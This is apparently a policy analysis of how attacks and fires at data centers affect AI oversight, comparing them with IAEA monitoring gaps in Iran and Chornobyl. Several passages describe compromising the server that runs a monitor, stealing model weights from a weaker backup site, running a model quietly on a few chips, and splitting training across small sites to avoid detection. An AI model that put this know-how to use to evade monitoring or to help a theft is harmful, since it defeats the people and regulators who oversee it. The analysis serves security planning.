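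Buying in a hurry also makes tampering harder to detect. Someone who handles a server before delivery could alter a part so that it copies data or lets an outsider in. A company that buys from its regular supplier can trace where a server has been, but this is harder when the server has passed through several resellers in different countries. The Insider doesn't suggest that anyone sold Yandex tampered equipment. For an AI developer, the worst place for such a part might be the server that runs the monitor, because an outsider could then make the monitor report no problems.

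A company in an emergency may think it lacks the time to check new machines. It can test them on an isolated network first and use those it trusts least for work that doesn't involve model weights or monitoring. Both precautions prolong the shortage a little.

The old hardware is also a risk, because a fire can destroy a building's doors and cameras but leave many of its drives readable. Some of those drives may hold private conversations or model weights, and a thief could take them while firefighters, insurers and repair crews come and go. The thief could then run the stolen weights without filters. Encryption largely protects the drives' contents if the key is stored elsewhere, but a key kept in the same building may survive along with the drives.

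Developers therefore need to keep an exact list of each site's drives at another location so that they can account for every drive. It is unclear whether Yandex left any drives behind in its damaged buildings.

### Whether recovery delays more dangerous models

Recovery also uses engineers and chips that would otherwise help build the next model. If that model would be more dangerous than the current one, delaying it could make people safer. In the rationing example, suppose 20 of the 30 lost units had been training the next model. If managers put customers first, training stops until replacements arrive.

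A leading developer has shown that it can pause training after an incident. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused AI training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Fortune reported. That incident was digital, so the pause is only an analogy for what might follow a fire. OpenAI also announced new security protocols at the time, whereas a company that pauses because it has lost its chips may lack the means to improve its safeguards.

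The delay also does not make the model that customers are already using any safer. If that model is a chatbot with modest abilities, running it with a weakened filter for a month may do little harm, and the benefit of delaying a much more capable agent by a month could outweigh that harm. The trade-off is worse if the current model is itself an agent with access to thousands of companies' systems.

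A delay in training may not delay the release. Suppose a developer plans six weeks of testing before a March release, and a fire delays training by four weeks. If managers keep the March date because a competitor is about to release its own model, the testers have two weeks left.

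## Moving models and data to other sites and countries

A developer that has lost a site can run its model somewhere else instead of waiting for repairs. The model itself travels easily. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill about two terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, they could reach another continent in

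16,000 ÷ 10 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. The filters, logs, staff and contracts around the model take longer to move, and some of the old site's legal protections may not apply at the new one.

### Who decides, and what they skip

Failover takes seconds to hours, and nobody decides on it at the time. Engineers choose the standby site months earlier, and if they don't compare its safeguards with the main site's when they choose it, nobody will do so during the outage. Failover between zones of one cloud region usually keeps the work in the same country.

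When failover doesn't work, perhaps because the standby site is damaged too, managers have to arrange an emergency transfer. Within days they must find a host with spare capacity, agree on terms, copy what they can and restart the service, possibly abroad. A security review of the new host could take longer than the move, so managers have a strong reason to postpone the review.

Decisions about where to build new sites take years and involve executives, investors and governments, so nobody has to skip a check for lack of time. A government may still relax one to win the investment.

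| Move | Time | Who decides | What people are most likely to skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic failover | Seconds to hours | Engineers, in advance | Comparing the standby site's filters and settings with the main site's |
| Emergency transfer | Days to weeks | Managers and customers, sometimes with a regulator | Security review of the new host, tests of safeguards, legal advice |
| New siting | Years | Executives, investors and governments | Little for lack of time; some rules may be part of the bargaining |

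### Leaving the Gulf

The drone strikes of March 2026 disabled two of the three AWS zones in the UAE, so failover between zones no longer worked for customers who relied on it. AWS told them to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later added the United States and Asia-Pacific as options and left customers to choose based on their operations and regulatory requirements, according to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026). Six months later, AWS was still telling clients to leave, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

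Moving out of the AWS region was hard while it was failing. The Stack reported on March 2 that, with two zones offline, attempts to put data into AWS's main storage service or take it out often failed. The news site EnterpriseAM got back online by moving to what it called "a new AWS jurisdiction" and restoring missing data by hand from its own machines. Still, Amazon said that many customers were already running successfully from other parts of the world.

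A customer that has moved its application may not yet have moved the rules about who can use it. AWS covers those rules in a separate guide, *How do I migrate my Security, Identity and Compliance resources*, one of a series on moving different kinds of resources. A team in a hurry will probably start with the problems its users complain about, which seldom include access that is too easy.

Despite the advice to go to Europe, companies redirecting their traffic preferred India and Singapore, according to Reuters reporting cited in Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*. Neither country has an AI law as broad as the European Union's, but this does not show that companies chose them for that reason. India is much closer to the Gulf than Europe is, so websites respond faster from there. Singapore is farther from Dubai than Frankfurt is, so companies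 must have chosen it for another reason, perhaps existing contracts or spare capacity.

A UAE bank normally needs the central bank's approval and the customer's written consent to send confidential customer data abroad, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers. After the strikes, the central bank issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data to foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Bankers told the trade site Unlock Blockchain that the central bank was considering each request separately, had named no preferred countries and had not changed the permanent rule. As of March 10, Semafor knew of no similar waiver elsewhere in the Gulf.

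*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) argues that customers under data-location rules "couldn't legally move" and had to endure the outage. The waiver shows that this claim is too strong for UAE banks. It may be right for hospitals and government agencies, for which no exception has been publicly reported.

The waiver relaxed a rule about where the banks' computers could be located, but their regulator still had to approve each move. An AI regulator could likewise approve a temporary site on condition that the developer shows its filters and monitors working there. The regulator would need the staff and knowledge to answer within a day or two.

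### Russia's transfers and its new reserve

Yandex arranged emergency transfers of its customers to three rival cloud companies, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, within a day or so of the first strike on its data centers in October 2026. Yandex told the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the three companies had assigned extra specialists, offered flexible payment terms and simplified sign-up.

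Yandex didn't specify which steps the companies dropped. Losing a check on who is renting the computers and what they plan to run would matter more than losing duplicate paperwork, especially if the customer wants to run a powerful AI agent. Dmitry Livshin, who runs an IT company, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that businesses would rather move to another provider in a couple of weeks than wait months for repairs. Two weeks is enough time for a basic security review if someone requires one.

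SecurityLab reported that Russia's digital ministry helped Yandex find additional data centers for its own services, and that the company had moved its most important services to reserve sites by October 14. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, credited capacity Yandex had prepared in advance. He didn't disclose which data centers provided the extra space, so outsiders cannot tell how well those sites protected the data.

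In early November, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets organizations temporarily use computing capacity abroad. A government subcommission must approve each case with the agreement of the FSB, Russia's security service. The decree also requires private data centers to reserve 10% of their space and power, though it exempts state bodies and enterprises, according to the Russian trade publisher Open Systems. The digital ministry has warned that the state could put operators that refuse under temporary management, CNews reported.

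Operators are struggling to find that reserve. ComNews' *10% под мандаты. Дата-центрам негде брать резерв* (2026) reports that the ministry calculates the 10% from the power of a site's grid connection. A site with a 50-megawatt connection would have to reserve 5 megawatts even if its halls could use only 40, so it would set aside one-eighth of its usable capacity. Market participants told the newspaper Kommersant that customers already occupied nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources. A 10% reserve could therefore take up most of what remains.

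The shortage explains much of the interest in foreign sites, including in Kazakhstan. Some companies have started to migrate, but one specialist told Kommersant that most wanted a backup abroad rather than to move their main systems there. Some were seeking backup sites in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan at the same time.

Russia's response has therefore given the state more control over where computing happens, even though it also created a way to move computing abroad. That control does not necessarily make AI safer. The FSB's approval may keep Russian data away from foreign governments, but there is no sign that approval depends on whether a model's monitor works at the new site.

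### The UAE's revised campus

The UAE plans to spread its largest AI project across the country instead of moving it to a safer one. The original plan was for a single campus in Abu Dhabi, covering 26 square kilometers and using 5 gigawatts of power. Officials began planning a network of data centers after the Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. They are also considering air defenses and underground construction.

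Reuters based the story on six unnamed people and couldn't establish how close the plan was to being final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. The story and G42's statement could both be true, because the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is going ahead with some extra protection, and most of the changes would affect later phases.

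If the other 4 gigawatts went to eight sites of 500 megawatts each, losing one site would remove a tenth of the project's capacity, whereas a disaster at a single campus housing the whole project could stop all of it. But each site would need working monitors and filters, and people who can reach it when something fails. More sites would also give the developer more chances to configure a filter wrongly.

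The UAE has a strong reason to keep the project at home. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for access to advanced American chips. Moving those chips to a third country would mean negotiating with the United States again.

Other companies are also staying in the region. AWS still plans to open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia in December 2026, according to Channel Insider's *AWS Targets December Launch for Saudi Arabia Cloud Region*. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes a speaker at a June forum who predicted that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. The article appeared in an Emirati newspaper, and such predictions are common at investment forums, but the Saudi plan supports this one. However, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that insurance for data centers in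 the region has become more expensive, which gives companies a reason to leave, and it expects the danger to outlast the war.

### Which laws still apply after an overnight move

Suppose a Californian company runs one of the world's most capable models at a data center in the EU, serving European businesses. The site burns down one night, and by the next morning the company is serving the same customers with the same model from a country with no AI law.

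The EU's AI Act still applies after a move, because its duties for general-purpose models fall on any company that supplies them in the EU, wherever the company or its computers are. For the most capable models, the company must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A new site outside Europe that runs such a model therefore needs adequate security under EU law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

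The answer would change if the company stopped serving Europe, because whether the Act applies depends mainly on where people obtain and use the model. The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, so a company with such a model might have had no duties under the Act even while the computers were in the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also continues to apply. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on where the model runs. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, including its measures for securing weights. If it makes an important change to the framework to accommodate the new site, it must publish the new version and explain the change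 within 30 days.

The company might not have to tell California about the fire or the move. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A fire that forces a model to run elsewhere with a weaker monitor doesn't obviously qualify.

American export controls concern chips more than models. They restrict which chips may go to which countries and users, so they help determine whether the destination has suitable hardware. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Because these controls change often, a developer that checked a backup country's status when it signed the contract needs to check again before sending anything there.

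Data-location laws can stop a company from moving a model's safeguards along with the model. The company may be allowed to send the weights abroad but not the logs, because logs contain customers' names, questions and files. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company needs a recognized legal basis to send personal data to a country whose protections the European Commission hasn't approved. It can prepare that basis in advance, usually with standard contract terms. A company that hasn't done this may restart the model abroad while the records its monitor uses to spot suspicious accounts stay in Europe.

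Bahrain's "data embassy" arrangements allow data stored there to remain under another country's rules, according to Gulf Business' *Bahrain and Qatar take diverging paths on data sovereignty*. Similar arrangements could let a European regulator keep its legal authority over logs at a foreign backup site. They would not protect the site from a missile, as what happened to AWS's Bahrain region shows.

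| Rule | What it depends on | The model on Tuesday morning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplying or using the model in the EU | Same duties, as long as Europeans are customers |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's training runs and revenue | Same duties |
| US chip export controls | The chips, their destination and their user | Limits on which hardware the new site may have |
| GDPR | Personal data | Logs and customer files need a legal basis to leave |
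| Local police, court and building powers | The place where the machines stand | The new country's officials replace the old one's |

The last row describes the most important practical change. The Commission can still fine the company, but it can't send local police into a building in another country, while the new host's government can. That government might also seize the machines or order the company's staff to hand over logs, and even a country with no AI law may have a powerful intelligence service.

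### RAND's security levels and the weakest copy

A backup site can make a model's weights less secure even if it never runs the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
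| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those same groups |

Nevo and colleagues described level 3 attackers as roughly ten experts with several months and $1 million, and level 5 attackers as a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. They expected that stopping level 5 attackers would take years of further investment.

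Model weights are only as secure as the least secure site that holds them, because a thief needs only one copy. If the main site is at security level 4 and the backup is at level 2, a criminal syndicate that could never get into the main site can take the same weights from the backup. The developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reaching level 4 at the main site, and that spending would not prevent this theft.

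A simple calculation shows how little the stronger site helps. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 0.1% at the main site and 5% at the backup, and that the two are independent. The chance that someone steals the weights from at least one of them is

1 − (0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 5.1%.

Making the main site perfectly secure would reduce the risk of theft only to 5%, while bringing the backup up to the main site's standard would reduce it to about 0.2%. Thieves also look for the easiest target, which is another reason to spend the next dollar on the backup.

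Extra copies therefore make a service more reliable but its weights less secure. This conflict is usually less serious for ordinary websites, because a stolen copy of a shop's software isn't much use to anyone. Encryption helps protect the backup copy while it is idle, but the backup site needs the key to run the model, and in an emergency it may need the key within minutes.

An emergency transfer is harder to secure than a planned backup. A developer short of chips may have to split its model's traffic among several hosts it has not inspected. If each of five hosts had an independent 1% annual chance of theft, the chance that the weights would be stolen from at least one of them in a year would be about 4.9%. When the developer moves back, each host has to delete its copy, and someone has to confirm that no backups remain.

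### What limits a move

The weights can cross a border in half an hour, but they need chips when they arrive. Suppose the lost site had 30,000 chips, and that each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The replacement site would need

30,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = 45 megawatts.

That is more than a third of the combined capacity of the three Yandex sites that drones hit, and few places keep so much power and so many advanced chips idle. A country with weak rules but little computing capacity can't take over a large AI service at short notice. SecurityLab draws a similar lesson from Yandex, which is large but still needed help from the state and the rest of the industry after losing several sites.

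Contracts can limit where a developer moves its models and data as much as the supply of electricity can. A hospital may have paid for a promise that its data stays in one country, and the developer could be sued for moving that data abroad to keep the model running.

Distance matters less for AI models than for many other services. Christian worries about the delay when Gulf customers use a cloud region on another continent. A payment system may exchange dozens of messages per transaction, so an extra tenth of a second on each adds up. Someone who already waits ten seconds for a model's answer won't notice that delay, and no customers are waiting during a training run. AI developers can therefore consider sites in more distant countries than a bank could.

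The shortage of chips does not prevent small moves either. If each chip has about 190 gigabytes of memory, 11 of them can hold the two terabytes of weights in the earlier example, and perhaps 16 could run the model comfortably. That is far too few to serve the public, but it could be enough to run a few agents for a company's own staff, in almost any country, without anyone outside the company noticing.

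### Whether disruption leads to weaker rules

One argument is that disruption pushes AI toward weaker regulation because developers and governments act in haste. A developer that has lost a site takes whatever capacity it can find, and governments waive rules to keep important services running. The UAE's bank waivers and Yandex's simplified transfers fit this pattern. If such exceptions became permanent, each attack could leave AI a little less regulated.

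Other evidence points the opposite way. AWS's first recommendation was Europe, which has some of the world's strictest laws on data and AI. In September 2026, the central bank that had issued the waivers introduced tougher standards on outages and cyberattacks, with a four-hour deadline for reporting major disruptions (Rasheed, *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*). It also has a "sovereign financial cloud", designed to keep banks' systems under its oversight, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect the project to bring closer supervision. Even Kazakhstan, the destination that interests Russian companies, adopted an AI law in 2025.

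The claim looks weak as a statement about law. None of these cases shows anyone choosing a country because its AI rules were lax, and a developer that keeps its European customers would gain little from doing so, since the AI Act would still apply to it. But the cases involve banks, shops and news sites, which had no reason to care about AI law. A developer that uses its model only internally has more to gain from moving somewhere obscure, and its move would be the hardest to detect.

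The concern that models will move to places with weaker safeguards is stronger for security and testing at the new site than for the law there. People in a hurry skip those checks whatever the local rules are, and the temporary arrangement can last. Customers who left AWS's Bahrain region, for example, still have no date for going back. A developer could pick a host overnight because it has spare chips and still be running the model there a year later, without having done the security review it postponed.

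## What regulators and inspectors can still see after an attack

An attack gives the owner of a computing site good reasons to take precautions that also reduce outside oversight. A company that expects a second strike may stop publishing where its machines are, spread them across smaller buildings and accept military help. It may also turn visitors away because the building is dangerous, and keep damage reports secret so that the attacker can't learn what worked.

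AI has no equivalent of the international inspectors who check the world's uranium, so most of the evidence here comes from nuclear sites and applies to AI by analogy. The drone strikes on Yandex in October 2026 are a smaller example but closer to AI.

### What outsiders learned about Yandex

Yandex quickly confirmed which data centers had shut down but took much longer to report on its supercomputers. After the third strike, Antoniuk noted that the company had not said how many cloud customers the attacks had affected.

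Yandex's new terms of service exclude liability for drone strikes, which Antoniuk points out could limit customers' ability to seek compensation. The terms may also keep information private, because fewer customers would probably go to court, where a judge can order a company to hand over records it would never publish. If an AI developer adopted similar terms, a customer harmed by an unmonitored agent during an outage might never see the logs. A regulator could still request them, because such terms bind only customers.

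Russia's digital ministry began working with the Defense Ministry on ways to protect Yandex's sites. There is no public report that the military limited what outsiders could learn about the sites. But a site with air defenses has secrets that an ordinary data center doesn't, and an evaluator might need a security clearance to enter. Sites built for AI could soon have the same problem, since the UAE is considering air defenses for its planned campus.

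Regulators can also lose their own systems. After the third strike, the Russian government's systems for veterinary oversight (VetIS) and pesticide tracing (Saturn) went into emergency mode. The agency responsible linked the disruption to a power outage in the Vladimir Region, The Insider reported. Drones had just hit a Yandex site there, so the strike probably caused the disruption, but this is unconfirmed. It is unclear how much inspectors could still do in emergency mode. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it kept developers' incident reports in the same cloud that the developers use, because one fire could then disable both a monitor and the regulator that should be told of the failure.

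### Two months without data from Chornobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, and install cameras and sensors, some of which send data to headquarters. They do this to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. An inspector who finds a seal intact can then rely on an earlier measurement, but if the record is broken, the inspector has to measure again and may never learn what happened during the gap.

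Russian forces occupied Ukraine's Chornobyl nuclear plant on February 24, 2022. The plant's monitoring systems stopped sending data to the IAEA in Vienna, according to the agency's *Update 15* (2022). By then, the same shift of about 210 technicians and guards had been living at the plant for 13 days, and Ukraine's nuclear regulator could reach it only by email.

The plant then lost its outside power. Diesel generators ran the systems for spent fuel and water, but the operator could not maintain radiation monitoring, ventilation or normal lighting, according to the IAEA's *Update 18* (2022). A developer short of chips might likewise give up some of its monitoring.

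IAEA staff visited in late April, after the Russian troops had left, and set up new satellite links. These ended a two-month gap in the data, according to the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022). A separate network of radiation monitors in the surrounding area had also stopped on the first day, and the IAEA did not receive its readings again until June 6.

This loss was fairly mild. Chornobyl's reactors had shut down years earlier, and staff had stopped handling nuclear material during the occupation, so little of it probably moved. Ukraine also wanted the inspectors back, so once they could reach the plant, the remaining problem was technical.

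### Iran's missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped inspections on the first day and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

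By September, the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's nuclear material. It estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Weapons typically use about 90%. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, could be enough for one weapon. The 60% material contains at most

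0.6 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kilograms

of it, or enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the same number and adds that the agency and Western powers believe most of the material survived.

The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the stockpile's estimated 440.9 kilograms, so the estimate was good when the bombing began. A year later, the agency still gave the same figure because it had no way to update it, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It could not give the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

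Iran may have moved the uranium. On the first day of the bombing, its foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has not told the agency where the material is.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By November 2026, inspectors had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

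#### Sites the bombs missed

Damage explains only part of inspectors' lost access. The June 2025 strikes spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, including three at the Bushehr power plant. In the months before its June 2026 report, the IAEA inspected Bushehr but had no access to the other ten.

Iran and the agency tried to restore inspections. In August 2025, Iran proposed that the agency request each visit to an undamaged facility separately. For damaged facilities, Iran would first submit a report and then negotiate access. In September, the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo covering all declared facilities, but Iran ended it on November 20. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

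Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, before anyone had inspected the plant. In November 2026, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have no earlier visit to compare it with, as they would at an older plant. Evaluators would be in the same position if a site burned down the day before they were due to test a new model there.

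The IAEA has fallen back on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to visit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names another tunnel complex, at Pickaxe Mountain, as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge program. If Iran did so, satellite images would show even less of the program.

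#### Who caused the loss

In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran for the lack of access, accusing it of "stonewalling" and citing Grossi's view that there was no technical obstacle (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that this reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

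Iran had reduced oversight long before the bombing. It stopped allowing many checks in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made after that. But its inspectors still had access to the enriched uranium until June 2025. It seems fair to say that the strikes drove the inspectors out and Iran then kept most of them from returning.

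A security manager at an AI company would recognize Iran's stated reasons. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA talks on inspections couldn't proceed under threat of attack. Iran also worried about leaks because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. It had also objected to two inspectors taking some pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna in May 2025, a month before the plant was bombed. The IAEA regretted the mistake but said the pages had not compromised the plant's security. An AI evaluator who knows a data center's layout could face similar suspicion after an attack.

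### The missing recordings from Karaj

A much smaller attack had already shown how a damaged site can become closed to inspectors. In June 2021, apparent sabotage hit a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, and Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, and Iran removed all of them, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA Iran moves centrifuge parts production out of disputed site* (2022). When inspectors saw the remains in September, the destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing, Bloomberg (2021) reported.

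The cameras had been recording for the IAEA, but under a temporary arrangement the agency could not collect the recordings. They therefore stayed in the building they documented, where an attack could destroy them. An AI developer's logs face the same risk if the only copy is kept at the same site as the servers.

Iran let inspectors service their equipment everywhere else that month but turned them away from the workshop at Karaj, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The agency couldn't replace the cameras there because Iran had classified the workshop as a crime scene, according to The Canberra Times' *Iran allows IAEA to reinstall site cameras*. That may have been a pretext, but police do close crime scenes, and after arson at a data center they could keep evaluators out and seize the logs as evidence.

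Iran agreed to new cameras in December, about six months after the attack. Grossi hoped they would help inspectors "put the story back together", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Within weeks Iran was moving production out of Karaj, and it later opened another workshop underground at Natanz. The IAEA installed cameras there too, according to WebJosh's *UN watchdog installs new cameras at Iran centrifuge workshop*. Moving a site underground hides it from satellites, but inspectors can still monitor it if the owner lets them in.

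### The dispute over Osirak

An attack may also push a whole program into hiding. On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor in Iraq. The conventional view is that the bombing may have kept Iraq from getting nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on Osirak had mixed effects. It led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a weapon. Before the attack, its pursuit of one had been "directionless and disorganized", according to the study, as quoted by USC Dornsife.

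According to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the Duelfer Report, the US investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the loss of the Osirak reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it forced Iraq into a more secretive enrichment program by the mid-1980s. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that inspectors would probably have caught any attempt.

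Supporters of the raid can answer that Iraq had been exploring a weapons option since the mid-1970s and might have pursued one in secret anyway. They can also argue that the slower route was a benefit. The foreword to a US Air Force study by Ford notes that people still often cite the raid as a model for preventive strikes.

Much of the dispute depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done without the attack, which nobody can observe. The attack's effect on oversight is easier to judge. France, which supplied the reactor, had promised to shut it down if it detected weapons work. The enrichment program that followed had no foreign partner watching it, and its size surprised the UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The strike could have delayed an Iraqi bomb and still left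 outsiders knowing less about the program.

### How far uranium resembles a model

Inspectors keep track of uranium with simple bookkeeping:

expected stock = previous stock + production − removals.

If inspectors returned to Iran and measured 400 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60%, they would know that up to 40.9 kilograms were missing, unless Iran had made more. Inspectors couldn't account for model weights this way, because they could find the original intact and still not know whether other copies existed.

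| | Nuclear program | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of what matters most | 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Iran | About two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, which fits on one drive |
| Making more of it | Needs an enrichment plant; Iran's three had over 20,000 centrifuges | Copying takes minutes |
| What satellites show | Buildings, damage and traffic, but little of what is underground | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which model is running |
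| What outsiders can check after a gap | The material they find | The model they get access to |

The comparison between chips and nuclear equipment is closer than the one between model weights and uranium, because inspectors can count chips. Suppose a site had 30,000 chips before a fire, 18,000 still work afterwards, and the owner reports that the other 12,000 burned. The figures match the original total, but only someone who examines the wreckage can confirm the loss. If the building stays closed for safety or as a crime scene, then, as with Iran's uranium, nobody can verify where the 12,000 chips are. They could be under the rubble or running somewhere else.

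AI is easier to inspect in one way, because an evaluator can test a model over the internet without visiting the site and find out what it can do today, even if nobody monitored it last month. But the test won't show what the model did during that time, or whether the developer has a more capable model that it hasn't offered for testing.

A gap in monitoring can also matter sooner with AI. Turning 60% uranium into a weapon requires further enrichment and other work, whereas an AI agent could delete a hospital's records in minutes. A one-month target for detecting trouble would be far too slow for such an agent.

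### Spreading a training run over many sites

Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects are probably easy to see currently because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development, which requires knowing where it happens. This visibility also matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

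A developer that fears attack has a reason to split its computing among smaller sites, which are harder to notice. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an assumption for illustration, finishing in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) requires

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

They need about 48 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. Divided equally among ten sites, that is 4.8 megawatts per site, less than a tenth of the capacity of Yandex's largest data center. An analyst looking at satellite images could easily mistake one of these sites for an ordinary commercial building.

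Whether the developer can escape regulation by splitting the run across sites depends on what the law measures. SB 53's threshold is based on the total operations used to train a model, so splitting the run makes no legal difference. A rule that made owners report any AI site above 20 megawatts would cover the single large site but none of the ten small ones. Even under SB 53, splitting the run would make it harder for outsiders to detect that a developer had understated its total, because no single site would look big enough to raise questions.

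If a developer splits a training run across several sites, the sites have to keep exchanging results, which requires fast connections and can slow training, and each site needs its own staff and security. Buying 32,000 advanced chips also leaves records of orders and shipments, wherever the chips are installed. The work of answering users is easier to divide among sites, because each site can handle a question without data from the others. A developer could therefore hide a finished model in small buildings more easily than it could hide the training of a new one.

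### When an attack brings more scrutiny

Attacks also draw public attention to computing sites. Before October 2026, few people outside Russia had reason to care where Yandex kept its supercomputers. Within days of the first strike, journalists had published which sites housed them, and The Insider put their combined computing capacity at 50.36 petaflops. If an AI developer had kept quiet about a site, an attack on it could attract more reporters than any regulator's request would have.

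After the strikes on Iran, the IAEA's governing board asked Grossi to report before each quarterly meeting on the uranium's locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels, and on Iran's centrifuges. The agency made its June 2026 report public within a week. But much of the report lists things the agency can't verify, because the board's request didn't give inspectors access to tunnels. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day the board made its request.

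Oversight worked better after San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. Officials obtained detailed figures on how many Waymo cars had stopped and for how long, and California introduced new rules. Waymo had a strong reason to answer because it needs the state's permission to operate. The IAEA, by contrast, can report Iran to the UN Security Council but can't send inspectors in without Iran's consent.

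The European Commission can request documents from an AI developer that sells to the public, and fine the company if it refuses. If the developer responds to an attack by moving its work into a military program, the Commission loses much of that power, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

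## How much delay an attack buys, and whether sabotage can serve safety

Some people argue that attacking AI computing sites could make the world safer by delaying more dangerous models. Whether an attack would do so depends on how long the delay lasts and what existing models do in the meantime.

### How long a loss of chips sets developers back

Developers are adding chips so quickly that losing some of them returns a developer to the computing power it had at a recent date. If a company's computing power doubles every nine months and it loses half, it will have as much as it had nine months earlier.

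More generally, suppose computing power doubles every *d* months and an attack destroys a share *f* of it. What survives has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) to return to the old level. Counting that growth in doublings gives the delay in months:

*D* = *d* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)).

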